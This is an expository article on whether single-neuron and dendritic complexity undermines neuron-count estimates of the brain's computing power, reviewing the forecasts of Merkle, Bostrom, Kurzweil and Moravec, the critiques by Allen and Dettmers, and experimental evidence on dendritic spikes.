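# Single-neuron and synaptic complexity as an objection to neuron-count estimates of the brain's computing power

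## How neuron counts became estimates of computing power, and what neuroscientists object to

A neuron-count estimate of the human brain's computing power multiplies the number of neurons, or of connections between them, by how many times a second each is active and by a fixed amount of computing each time. From the late 1980s onwards, engineers and futurists used such estimates to forecast machine intelligence, extending the trend in computer speed to find the year in which a machine would match the brain. Critics, neuroscientists among them, object that this arithmetic treats a living cell as a switch and a connection as a single number, when both do much more. If the critics are right, the brain has more computing power than the estimates suggest and the forecasts are too early, by an amount that depends on what goes on inside single cells.

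### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are the cells that carry most of the brain's fast signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre called the axon that sends them. The cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon to its endings. The cell's firing rate is the number of spikes it fires per second.

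Each ending meets another cell at a synapse, usually on one of that cell's dendrites, with a thin gap between the two. An arriving spike can make the ending release a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and opens channels in the receiving cell, slightly raising or lowering its voltage. Modellers usually represent the expected size of this voltage change with one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and neuroscientists think much of learning consists of such changes.

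Azevedo and colleagues published the most widely used count of human neurons in 2009. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) quotes their figure of 86.1 billion neurons in the adult male brain, give or take 8.1 billion, and about as many cells of other kinds. According to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only 16 billion of the neurons, or 19 percent, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet on which perception, language and planning largely depend. Three studies of the cortex averaged 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals within each study differed by a factor of two or more. Nearly all the other neurons are in the cerebellum, a dense structure at the back of the head best known for helping to coordinate movement. Because neurons are spread so unevenly, raw totals can mislead. *The elephant brain in numbers*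 (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human figure, with 251 billion of them in the cerebellum.

Synapses are harder to count, because only an electron microscope shows them and they start to decay soon after death. Most of the estimates that Carlsmith collected fall between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. (10^14 is a one followed by fourteen zeros, a hundred trillion.)

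### The formula

Engineers often give the speed of a computer in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second: the number of single arithmetic steps, such as one addition or one multiplication, that the machine performs each second. To put the brain on the same scale, one needs an exchange rate between events at synapses and steps of arithmetic. The usual formula is:

computing power = number of synapses × mean firing rate × operations per synaptic event

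Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of spikes that reach synapses each second, and the third converts that number into operations. If one operation is counted each time a spike reaches a synapse, 10^14 synapses at 0.1 spikes per second give an estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s, and 10^15 synapses at one spike per second give 10^15 FLOP/s.

The single operation is an addition. A spike either arrives or does not, so a simple model only needs to add the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's running voltage each time one arrives. This reasoning treats the cell as a point neuron, which has no spatial structure and fires when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Carlsmith cites estimates that a synaptic weight holds from less than one bit to about five bits of information, and guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough for the addition, instead of the standard 32-bit.

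The low estimates of firing rates are based mainly on the brain's limited energy supply. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second, but spikes use a lot of energy. In 2003, Lennie calculated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. By the same calculation, an average of 1.8 would require more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings often give higher rates, though they probably oversample the most active neurons. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted used 1 to 10 spikes per second, so the high end of the range could rise tenfold with no change in assumptions about how neurons work.

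The formula also implicitly assumes that a synapse requires no computation when it isn't receiving a spike. Many simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. At one update per millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second. The total number of operations also depends on how much arithmetic each update takes.

### Earlier estimates from the same formula

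Earlier writers multiplied the same quantities and got larger answers, chiefly because they assumed that neurons fire more often. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989) multiplied 10^15 synapses by about 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. He then checked this figure against the brain's energy supply. By his calculation, a nerve impulse dissipates about 5 × 10^-15 joules per millimetre, so if the brain spends 10 watts on signalling, its impulses can travel a combined distance of at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second. Merkle guessed that an impulse passes roughly one synapse per millimetre, which gives 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second, a fifth of his first estimate.

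In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons seem to fire together only to make their signal detectable above the noise.

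Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, popularised forecasts of this kind. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he assumed that the brain has 10^14 connections, each capable of 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he gave each connection a reset time of five milliseconds, which implies the same rate, and rounded the total to 10^16 before adding an allowance for dendrites.

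| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Cost of one event | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 FLOP | 10^13 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^15 | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10^15 |
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5 × 10^17 |

The units do not quite match, since a bit or a "calculation" is not a FLOP, but the firing rates differ far more than the units do, with the largest 2,000 times the smallest. The rough agreement of the older estimates does not show that they are right, because, as Carlsmith points out, they share one method, and a flaw in it would make them all wrong.

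Critics tend to overlook that overestimating how often neurons fire can offset underestimating how much computation each spike involves. Kurzweil assumed that a synapse receives 200 spikes per second. If it receives only one, his total allows 200 operations per spike instead of one, so it could still be close to correct.

### Scaling up from the retina

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) instead started from the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, whose job engineers had already learned to do with computers. This avoided having to estimate how much computation each synapse requires. The optic nerve, which carries the retina's output, has about a million fibres, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such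 detection. A million detections, at 100 instructions each, ten times per second, come to 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10^14 instructions per second.

That works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron. His figure was for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each one.

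This makes the retina method less vulnerable to objections about complexity inside neurons, because whatever a retinal cell's dendrites compute is already reflected in the output that the vision program has to match. The method's weak points are its assumptions that the program does everything the retina does and that the rest of the brain resembles the retina. The estimate also depends on the measure used to scale from the retina to the brain. Moravec's own chapter gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by cells would have multiplied by 1,000 and given 10^12. Merkle did scale by cells. He assumed ten times as much arithmetic in the retina as Moravec did and, because textbooks of the time disagreed about the number of neurons in the brain, arrived at a range of 10^12 to 10^14. Carlsmith gives retina-based estimates less weight than those that start from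 synapses, mainly because he is unsure how much computing it takes to fully replicate the retina's functions and how far the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Some estimates based on recent deep-network models of retinal neurons are higher, but he treats those as weak evidence.

### From a figure to a date

A forecaster who has a figure for the brain needs two more numbers: the speed of present computers and the time in which that speed doubles. The wait is then

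years = doubling time × log2 (brain estimate ÷ present speed)

Bostrom's paper gives the plainest example of the procedure. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching Moravec's 10^14 required a machine 67 times faster, or six doublings. Bostrom allowed either 12 or 18 months per doubling and expected the hardware between 2004 and 2008. His own upper figure of 10^17 required sixteen doublings, which he expected between 2015 and 2024. The date depends on the logarithm of the estimate, so, as he wrote in a note, a tenfold increase would delay the upper date by only three to five years.

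Kurzweil and Moravec based their forecasts on the price of computing power rather than on the single fastest machine, reasoning that nobody would dedicate a national supercomputer to building one artificial person. In the memoir *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls first calculating in the 1980s that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and that a $10,000 computer would match this by about 2020 or 2030. In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second within about twenty years.

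The hardware forecasts have a mixed record. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, within the period Bostrom had predicted. In 2020, by Carlsmith's figures, a $10,000 graphics chip delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s, ten times what Moravec had expected for the money at the early end of his range. Kurzweil's price forecast was far too optimistic. At the rate Carlsmith quotes, $1,000 bought roughly 10^13 FLOP/s, about 1/2,000 of what Kurzweil had predicted.

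These writers all thought that a machine would need the right software as well as powerful hardware to think. Kurzweil gave a chapter of his 2005 book to software and allowed about ten years between brain-scale computers and human-level machines. Moravec called computing power the pacing factor because, in his experience, programs improved about as fast as researchers got better machines. The dispute with the critics starts with software, because a date for the hardware is much less useful if nobody can write the software until there is a science of the brain.

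### The complexity brake

In October 2011, *Technology Review* published "The Singularity Isn't Near", by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. The singularity, which Kurzweil placed around 2045, is the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Allen and Greaves did not dispute that computers would get faster, but in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they argued that the necessary software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which neuroscience had barely begun to provide.

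They did not expect it to catch up quickly either, because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves thought the brain was a particularly bad case. In the extract printed in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so the brain's structure gets harder to understand as researchers learn more. They accepted that this must eventually stop, because the brain is a finite set of cells that obeys physics. Until then, they expected irregular progress, with long stretches of laboratory work between insights that come at unpredictable times.

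Christof Koch, chief scientist of the brain institute that Allen founded, quantified this worry, as the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar describes in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. Koch asked how many groupings of components a biologist might have to examine to know how they all interact. Three components allow 5 groupings, and ten allow 115,975. For the two million neurons of a visual cortex, he estimated that the work would take about ten million years, even if the tools improved as fast as computer chips have. Koch also noted that if the components form modules, biologists can do what engineers do with electronic circuits, which is to study the connections between modules and ignore most of the rest. It is unknown whether the brain is modular enough for this to work.

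Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*. He began by complaining that Allen had apparently not read Kurzweil's 2005 book, which he had written partly to answer the charge that the brain is too complicated. His main argument, also reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, is that the genome is too small to specify a unique design for every circuit in the brain. Such a design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to write down, and he put the relevant content of the genome at tens of millions of bytes. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repetition, with about a billion similar pattern-recognising units in the cortex, by his count, and billions of repeated patterns in the cerebellum. He granted that learning adds a great deal of information, but said it does the same for an artificial system. He also denied wanting to simulate a brain from the bottom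 up without understanding it, and said he wanted neuroscientists to work out what each type of neuron and each module does so that engineers could borrow the methods.

The genome argument counts against the idea that every circuit needs its own theory, but it has no bearing on how much computing the brain does. A short set of instructions can specify a process that takes a great deal of computation to run. A few genes for ion channels, expressed in billions of cells, could produce activity that takes any amount of arithmetic to simulate.

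Allen and Greaves's argument has a different weakness. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, outlined the argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) and listed three ways they considered to get the software: understand the brain, copy a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake applies directly to the first two. For the third, Allen and Greaves claimed that AI research was also progressing too slowly, but AI Impacts found too little in their article to judge that claim. Machine learning makes the third way much less dependent on neuroscience because, as Carlsmith put it in 2020, training turns computing power and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make.

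### Dettmers's larger number

Tim Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, criticized Kurzweil's estimate in a 2015 blog post. He wrote that it relies on the numbers of neurons and synapses and a firing rate of about 200 per second, and leaves out most of what neuroscientists had learned since. He pointed to findings that the brain's connections process signals as well as transmit them, that neurons can learn without firing, and that neurons switch genes on and off to make the proteins they currently need.

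Most of the extra computing in Dettmers's estimate comes from electrical events in the dendrites. Parts of a dendrite can produce small spikes, which strengthen signals in nearby branches and may set off a full spike at the cell body. Dettmers concluded that a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network, a type of artificial network that slides a set of filters across an image. He therefore estimated 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, about 50,000 times Kurzweil's 1999 figure and nearly two million times what he took to be the practical speed of the fastest computer of 2013. He called his estimate a lower bound because it left out proteins and genes, and he thought a singularity this century was unlikely.

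Dettmers tests the objection the right way, by replacing "more complex" with a number that other people can check, but his number is shaky. He gives the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses, but his averages per neuron (25,000 in the cerebellum, 5,000 to 15,000 elsewhere) imply nearly 200 times as many. He accepts an average rate of 200 spikes per second, at least 200 times what the brain's energy budget seems to allow. He also assigns almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, but almost all of its important functions to the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain that includes the cortex. On that view, most of his 10^21 comes from a structure that contributes rather little of what forecasters want from a machine. He argues that neuroscience doubles its knowledge every year or so, which would make Kurzweil's sources hopelessly old. But new knowledge can also lower an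 estimate, and the work on energy and firing rates lowered it a great deal.

### Hard to understand, or expensive to run

Allen and Greaves, like Dettmers, say that the brain is more complex than neuron counts suggest, but they draw a different conclusion from it. They argue that neuroscientists will take longer to work out how the brain functions, while Dettmers argues that a computer needs more operations per second to do what the brain does. Allen and Greaves's argument would be unaffected if the brain turned out to run on 10^13 FLOP/s, and a complete theory of the brain would not in itself refute Dettmers.

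Some systems need little computing power to run but are still very hard to understand. Jonas and Kording showed this in 2017 with the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They simulated the chip, which let them observe and alter every part of it, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a biological example. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. A shortage of FLOP/s can hardly be the reason. A gas, by contrast, can be described very well as a whole by a few laws, even though following every molecule would overwhelm any computer.

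The gas example also shows why an estimate in FLOP/s means little unless we know what the model is for. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that neuroscientists can use any number of computer cycles on one neuron because they want to reproduce its chemistry and electricity in detail, while a forecaster needs only the features of the cell's response that affect what the network as a whole can do. A model that keeps those features and performs the brain's tasks is called a task-sufficient model here. It may need far less computing than a faithful copy. Bostrom expected that it would, and that simple standard units could stand in for neurons. He acknowledged that neurons combine inputs over time in complicated ways, but thought a finer time step, requiring about ten times the computing, would account for this.

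That was a bet, and experts still disagree about it. Some of those Carlsmith interviewed start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that anything more is necessary, while others start from the full biology and ask for evidence that any of it can safely be left out. So little is known about what most brain circuits are for that either side can maintain its position for a long time if the other has to supply the proof.

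Most of what follows is about how much computation it takes to model the brain's mechanisms, because this can be estimated one mechanism at a time. A useful test from Carlsmith is that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. If it does, one can ask how many operations a model needs to reproduce the change, and how often it must perform them.

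## What dendrites compute

The usual formula treats a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs as if every synapse were on the cell body. In real neurons, most synapses are on dendrites, some more than a millimetre from the cell body, and how a signal changes on its way there depends on where it starts and which neighbouring synapses are active. If this affects when the cell fires, one addition per arriving spike is not enough to describe the neuron's computation.

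Nearly all the evidence comes from pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex and of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation. A pyramidal neuron has short basal dendrites around its cell body and one long apical dendrite, which extends towards the surface of the brain, gives off thin side branches and ends in a tuft. The largest pyramidal neurons have their cell bodies in layer 5 of the cortex, counting from the surface down, and their apical dendrites pass through almost all the layers above. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency* (Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi, 2023), the basal dendrites typically receive signals from earlier stages of processing, while signals from higher areas more often arrive on the apical dendrite, so the two kinds of input tend to start at opposite ends of the cell.

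### From synapse to spike

Without voltage-sensitive channels, a dendrite would behave like a leaky cable. When an excitatory synapse is active, positive ions flow in and the local voltage rises. The charge spreads along the branch in both directions while some leaks out through the membrane, so the signal shrinks with distance.

Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018), in *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, measured how much voltage is lost along dendrites by attaching electrodes at two points on the same layer 5 neuron, in slices of brain tissue from rats and neurosurgical patients. A steady voltage fell by half over about 450 micrometres in both species, but human dendrites are much longer. In one rat cell, the electrode near the main fork of the apical dendrite was 536 micrometres from the cell body, while the comparable site in a human cell was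 1,256 micrometres away. If the voltage keeps halving every 450 micrometres, 44 percent of a steady voltage at the rat site reaches the cell body, compared with only 14 percent from the human site.

Neighbouring inputs on a passive cable also weaken each other. The current through an open synapse depends on the gap between the local voltage and a fixed level near zero millivolts. An active synapse narrows that gap for the synapse beside it, so the two together deliver less current than the sum of what each would deliver alone. Scattered inputs would therefore drive a passive cell more strongly than clustered ones.

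NMDA receptors can reverse this. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex release the transmitter glutamate, which acts on two main types of receptor. AMPA receptors open whenever glutamate binds to them. NMDA receptors also bind glutamate, but at the resting voltage a magnesium ion plugs the channel, and little current flows until other activity raises the local voltage enough to push the ion out. The current that then enters raises the voltage further and unplugs more receptors. If enough neighbouring synapses are active within a few tens of milliseconds, this feedback becomes self-sustaining and produces an NMDA spike, a surge in voltage that can last for a tenth of a second or more. The spike usually stays within one branch, because the receptors farther along have no glutamate bound to them and cannot open.

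Dendrites also contain voltage-gated sodium channels, the type that produces the ordinary spike in the axon. Nearly simultaneous inputs to a thin branch can open enough of them to trigger a local sodium spike, which ends within a few milliseconds. Layer 5 cells have a third kind of event, the calcium spike. Calcium channels are dense around the upper part of the apical dendrite, and when the voltage there crosses a threshold, they generate a spike lasting tens of milliseconds. In rats, this spike is strong enough to reach the cell body and make it fire a rapid burst instead of a single spike.

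When the cell body fires, the spike travels down the axon and back into the dendrites. In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) tracked these back-propagating spikes in living mice, using a dye whose brightness changes with voltage. In layer 2/3 cells of the cortical area that receives signals from the whiskers, the spike shrank to about a third of its size over 211 micrometres. Its peak was delayed by 1.5 milliseconds at 50 micrometres from the cell body and by 4 milliseconds at 280 micrometres.

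How well a spike reached the distant branches depended on the neuron's recent firing. There, the first spike of a train was half as large as spikes later in the train, and spikes 50 to 100 milliseconds after the start were larger than those that followed. Earlier experiments by the same group suggest that the first spike is small because potassium channels in the outer dendrite weaken it before shutting off over about 15 milliseconds, and that later spikes shrink because sustained firing leaves fewer sodium channels able to open. An increase in firing rate therefore reaches the outer dendrites better than either a lone spike or steady rapid firing does.

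In layer 5 cells, a burst of back-propagating spikes can itself trigger the calcium spike, which can then prolong the burst. A formula that only models signals travelling from synapses to the cell body leaves out this feedback loop between the two ends of the cell.

### One layer or two

A point neuron can be written as

y = g(Σ w_i x_i)

where x_i is the activity of input i, w_i is its synaptic weight, and g turns the total into an output, for example by giving 1 when the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Only the total matters. Any two patterns of input with the same weighted sum produce the same output, wherever on the cell the synapses are.

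Dendritic subunits can be added with a second function, s, that acts on each subunit before the cell body combines the results:

y = g(Σ_j a_j s(Σ_i w_ij x_i))

Here w_ij is the weight of input i on subunit j, and a_j is how strongly that subunit affects the cell body. Modellers usually give s an S shape, so that weak input to a subunit has little effect, input near the threshold has a disproportionately large effect, and the response levels off beyond that. The formula is the same as that of a small artificial neural network with one hidden layer, except that each synapse in a real dendrite connects to only one place, so most of the w_ij are zero.

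As a hypothetical example, a cell has four branches, and every active synapse contributes 1 unit. A branch that receives less than 4 units passes them on unchanged, but one that receives 4 or more produces a local spike worth 10. All the a_j are 1, and the cell fires if the total at the cell body is at least 8.

| Active synapses | Point neuron's total | Total with subunits | Does the cell with subunits fire? |
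|---|---|---|---|
| Four on one branch | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| One on each of four branches | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | No |
| Eight on one branch | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Four on each of two branches | 8 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Yes |

The point neuron responds identically to the first two rows at any threshold, because its total is 4 in both. In the last two rows, four more inputs to a branch that has already spiked add nothing, because its output has levelled off, while four inputs to an inactive branch double the result. If the cell's threshold were raised to 20, it would fire only when at least two branches produced local spikes at once, because one spike and three weakly active branches add up to at most 19.

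Experiments on slices of rat cortex support the S shape. Two moderately strong inputs within about 40 micrometres of each other on one thin branch produce a response well above the sum of their separate responses, and blocking the NMDA receptors removes most or all of the excess. Inputs to different branches add linearly, except when they are very strong. But inputs more than 80 micrometres apart on a single branch also add almost linearly, so a subunit is more like a sliding window than a whole branch, and the number of subunits in a cell depends partly on where one chooses to set their boundaries.

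In the best-known test of the two-layer formula, *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003) simulated a pyramidal cell from CA1, a region of the hippocampus. Their detailed compartmental model divided the cell into many small electrical pieces and solved equations for each. They activated dozens of synapses at high frequency in many arrangements across the apical dendrites and recorded how fast the cell fired. They then tried to predict the firing rate with a simple formula that treated each of the several dozen thin terminal branches as a subunit with an S-shaped response. Carlsmith reports that this formula, a two-layer network, explained 94 percent of the variance in the model's responses, against 82 percent for a one-layer network.

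The second layer removed two thirds of the error, so the model cell's dendrites computed something that a weighted sum could not reproduce. But the weighted sum already accounted for most of the response, and the improvement took only a few dozen extra units in a cell with thousands of synapses. The network also had the easier task of predicting an average firing rate rather than the timing of individual spikes. Networks that predict a model cell's spikes to the millisecond have had to be much larger.

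The result cannot show that a real neuron is a two-layer network, because a simulated cell contains only the mechanisms its makers put in. Earlier models, including the two-layer one, also let each input contribute to the cell's response in only one way. In *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel fitted flexible models of how CA1 cells turn incoming spikes into voltage at the cell body, and found that the best description had two different architectures working in parallel. A single tree of subunits may therefore be too simple even for the kind of cell that inspired it.

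Estimates of how many dendritic subunits can act at once are in the dozens or lower. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes simulations in which the dendrites of a human layer 2/3 cell could produce about 25 NMDA spikes simultaneously and independently, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Both numbers are small compared with the thousands of synapses each cell receives.

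### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) found dendrites in which more excitation can produce a smaller response, which never happens with an S-shaped subunit. They recorded from slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from epilepsy patients, and discovered a type of calcium spike in the apical dendrites of layer 2/3 cells. These spikes were tallest when the stimulus only just reached the threshold, and stronger stimuli made them smaller. An ordinary spike is all or none, so its height doesn't depend on the strength of the stimulus.

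A response of this shape can compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that inputs X and Y each bring the dendrite just to its threshold:

| X | Y | Excitation of the dendrite | Dendritic spike | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | None | None | 0 |
| On | Off | At threshold | Large | 1 |
| Off | On | At threshold | Large | 1 |
| On | On | Twice threshold | Small | 0 |

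No point neuron can compute exclusive-or, which requires firing when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on. Call the neuron's threshold θ, which must be above zero or the cell would fire with both inputs off. To fire for X alone it needs w_X ≥ θ, and to fire for Y alone it needs w_Y ≥ θ. The two weights then add up to at least 2θ, so the cell also fires when both inputs are on. This is why textbooks use exclusive-or as the standard example of a problem that needs a network with more than one layer. Ordinary S-shaped subunits do not help if all the connections are excitatory, because every step of the two-layer formula then rises with its input.

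The recordings showed the unusual spikes, but the exclusive-or comes from a computer simulation, as Poirazi's laboratory, which did the modelling, says on its site dendrites.gr. The site also calls the result a major discovery because researchers had thought that the computation required an elaborate multi-layer network. In fact a simple network is enough. It needs two excitatory inputs, an output neuron and one inhibitory neuron that fires only when both inputs are on and can silence the output. A dendrite of this type therefore saves a cell or two, which is remarkable for a single branch but does not suggest that a neuron is equivalent to thousands of simple units.

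As *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes the simulation, the apical dendrite performs the exclusive-or, while the cell body performs something closer to an ordinary "or". Only the cell body's spikes travel down the axon, so the exclusive-or reaches other neurons only if the dendritic spike determines whether the cell body fires. That depends on the activity of the other synapses at the time.

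Matthew Larkum, who led the experiments, said researchers do not yet know how these dendrites behave when the whole brain is active, according to ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre to which he belongs. He also noted that almost nothing is known about them in other species, so it is unclear whether human dendrites are unusually complex or rodent ones unusually simple.

### What reaches the cell body

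Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found that the longer dendrites of human neurons divide the cell into more separate compartments, as the researchers expected, but that the distant compartments have less influence on whether the cell fires. The extra length therefore may not make human neurons more powerful. In rat neurons, current injected near the main fork of the apical dendrite set off a wide dendritic spike together with a burst at the cell body. At the comparable site in a human neuron, it set off a narrower dendritic spike that died out before reaching the cell body. Human neurons also burst much less when the experimenters stimulated the cell body directly.

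When the experimenters held the voltage of a rat neuron's cell body fixed, so that it could not fire, the dendritic spikes became as narrow as human ones. When they held the dendrite's voltage fixed instead, the cell body stopped bursting. Weakening the connection between the dendrite and the cell body was enough to make a rat neuron behave like a human one in these respects, so the difference between the species does not seem to come from a different set of channels.

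A remote branch that the cell body hardly disturbs can combine its inputs independently, as a theory of many subunits requires. But a local spike that never reaches the cell body has no immediate effect on any other neuron. By Carlsmith's test, it would matter only through lasting changes to the synapses or by adding to events elsewhere in the same cell. The experiments used one current-injecting electrode at a time in slices, without the thousands of inputs that a neuron receives in a living brain, so they do not show how often several weak events together succeed where a single one fails.

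Active dendrites can make a neuron's behavior simpler. Signals weaken as they spread passively, so a synapse on the apical tuft would have less effect than an identical one near the cell body. Voltage-gated channels along the dendrite can compensate by boosting the distant signals. The cell body then receives something close to a weighted sum, as if every synapse had injected its current there directly. Carlsmith reports this argument from the theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, among others. He also cites a 2019 model by Li and colleagues that reproduced the voltage at the cell body of a neuron with complex dendrites. The model keeps the point neuron and adds one current to represent how inputs on different parts of the dendrites interact.

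Channels in the dendrite are therefore not by themselves evidence for extra computing, since they may be what makes the weighted sum work in a cell of awkward shape. They may do both, with weak, scattered inputs adding up almost linearly and strong clusters of inputs setting off local spikes. The slice experiments found roughly this pattern.

Even when a dendrite clearly computes something, the computation may take little computing power to reproduce. Locusts jump away from objects about to hit them, and a single large neuron in their visual system helps detect the approach. Carlsmith notes that biologists think this cell's channels and membranes implement a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A program that only has to produce the warning can do this arithmetic directly, without the many equations needed to simulate the channels.

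### Recordings from living animals

Slices lack the brain's normal activity, so the effects described so far might be rare in an animal behaving normally. Calcium spikes, at least, do occur in living animals. *In vivo dendritic calcium dynamics in deep-layer cortical pyramidal neurons* (1999) documented them in the apical dendrites of rats, where they accompanied bursts at the cell body and occurred when the experimenters stimulated the whiskers. It has been much harder to determine how common such events are and how far they are independent of the cell body.

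The most striking figures come from *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats* (Moore, Ravassard and colleagues, 2017). In a moving animal, a sharp electrode soon kills any thin dendrite it punctures. To record without puncturing, the researchers implanted nine rats with tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires that normally detect the spikes of nearby cells from outside those cells. Glial cells, which are non-neuronal brain cells, gradually form a sheath around an implanted tetrode. The researchers reasoned that this sheath might sometimes trap a piece of dendrite against the wires and seal it off from its surroundings, so that the tetrode could measure the voltage inside the dendrite.

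This happened 25 times with 194 tetrodes. The resulting signals were more than ten times as large as ordinary extracellular spikes, lasted much longer and had the opposite polarity. They looked like dendritic sodium spikes in brain slices. Some recordings continued for four days without deteriorating, which makes injury an unlikely explanation. During deep sleep the dendrites produced 7.1 spikes per second, while cell bodies recorded at the same time on nearby tetrodes produced 1.6. Moore and colleagues put the ratio at about five in sleep and ten when the rats were exploring. The dendritic spikes carried roughly as much information about the rats' movements as the spikes of cell bodies did.

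If dendrites spike this often, they use a lot of energy. Moore and colleagues suggested that dendritic spikes could account for most of the energy neural tissue uses, and Carlsmith remarks that the brain is unlikely to use scarce energy for something useless. Frequent dendritic spikes would also leave less energy for spikes in axons, whose low average rate keeps neuron-count estimates low.

However, the dendrites and cell bodies belonged to different neurons, so the recordings cannot show how many dendritic spikes made their own cell fire, or how many were triggered by its firing. Moore and colleagues call the dendrites "putative" because they inferred what they were recording from the shape of the signal. Nobody knows, also, whether dendrites that happen to get caught in a glial sheath are typical.

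Later experiments that imaged both ends of the same neuron showed, by contrast, that active dendrites are common. In *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2019) used a dye that lights up when calcium enters the cell. They imaged cell bodies in the visual cortex of five awake mice almost simultaneously with the same cells' apical dendrites, about 360 micrometres higher. The dendrite was active in 156 of 157 pairs. In separate recordings from slices, the dendritic signal appeared with dendritic spikes or fast bursts from the cell body, but not with slow back-propagating spikes.

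They were seldom active alone. Weighted by size, about 97 percent of the activity at either end coincided with activity at the other. Running and watching films made the cells more active but did not change the correlation. The researchers took this as evidence that dendritic spikes are an essential part of what a layer 5 cell does. The correlation also counts against the idea that dozens of branches act independently, at least along the apical trunk. The dye and the imaging rate, about 15 images per second, were too slow to show which end became active first, and calcium imaging can miss brief sodium spikes of the kind Moore and colleagues reported.

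Wong-Campos and colleagues avoided that problem by imaging voltage. They recorded several apical branches of each layer 2/3 cell at once, and the voltage rose and fell largely in step across them. In awake mice, they saw 77 back-propagating spikes per minute and 3.25 brief events per minute that stayed in one branch, or about one local event for every 24 spikes from the cell body. They never saw a local event trigger a spike at the cell body. Moore and colleagues, by contrast, had found several dendritic spikes for each spike of a typical cell body.

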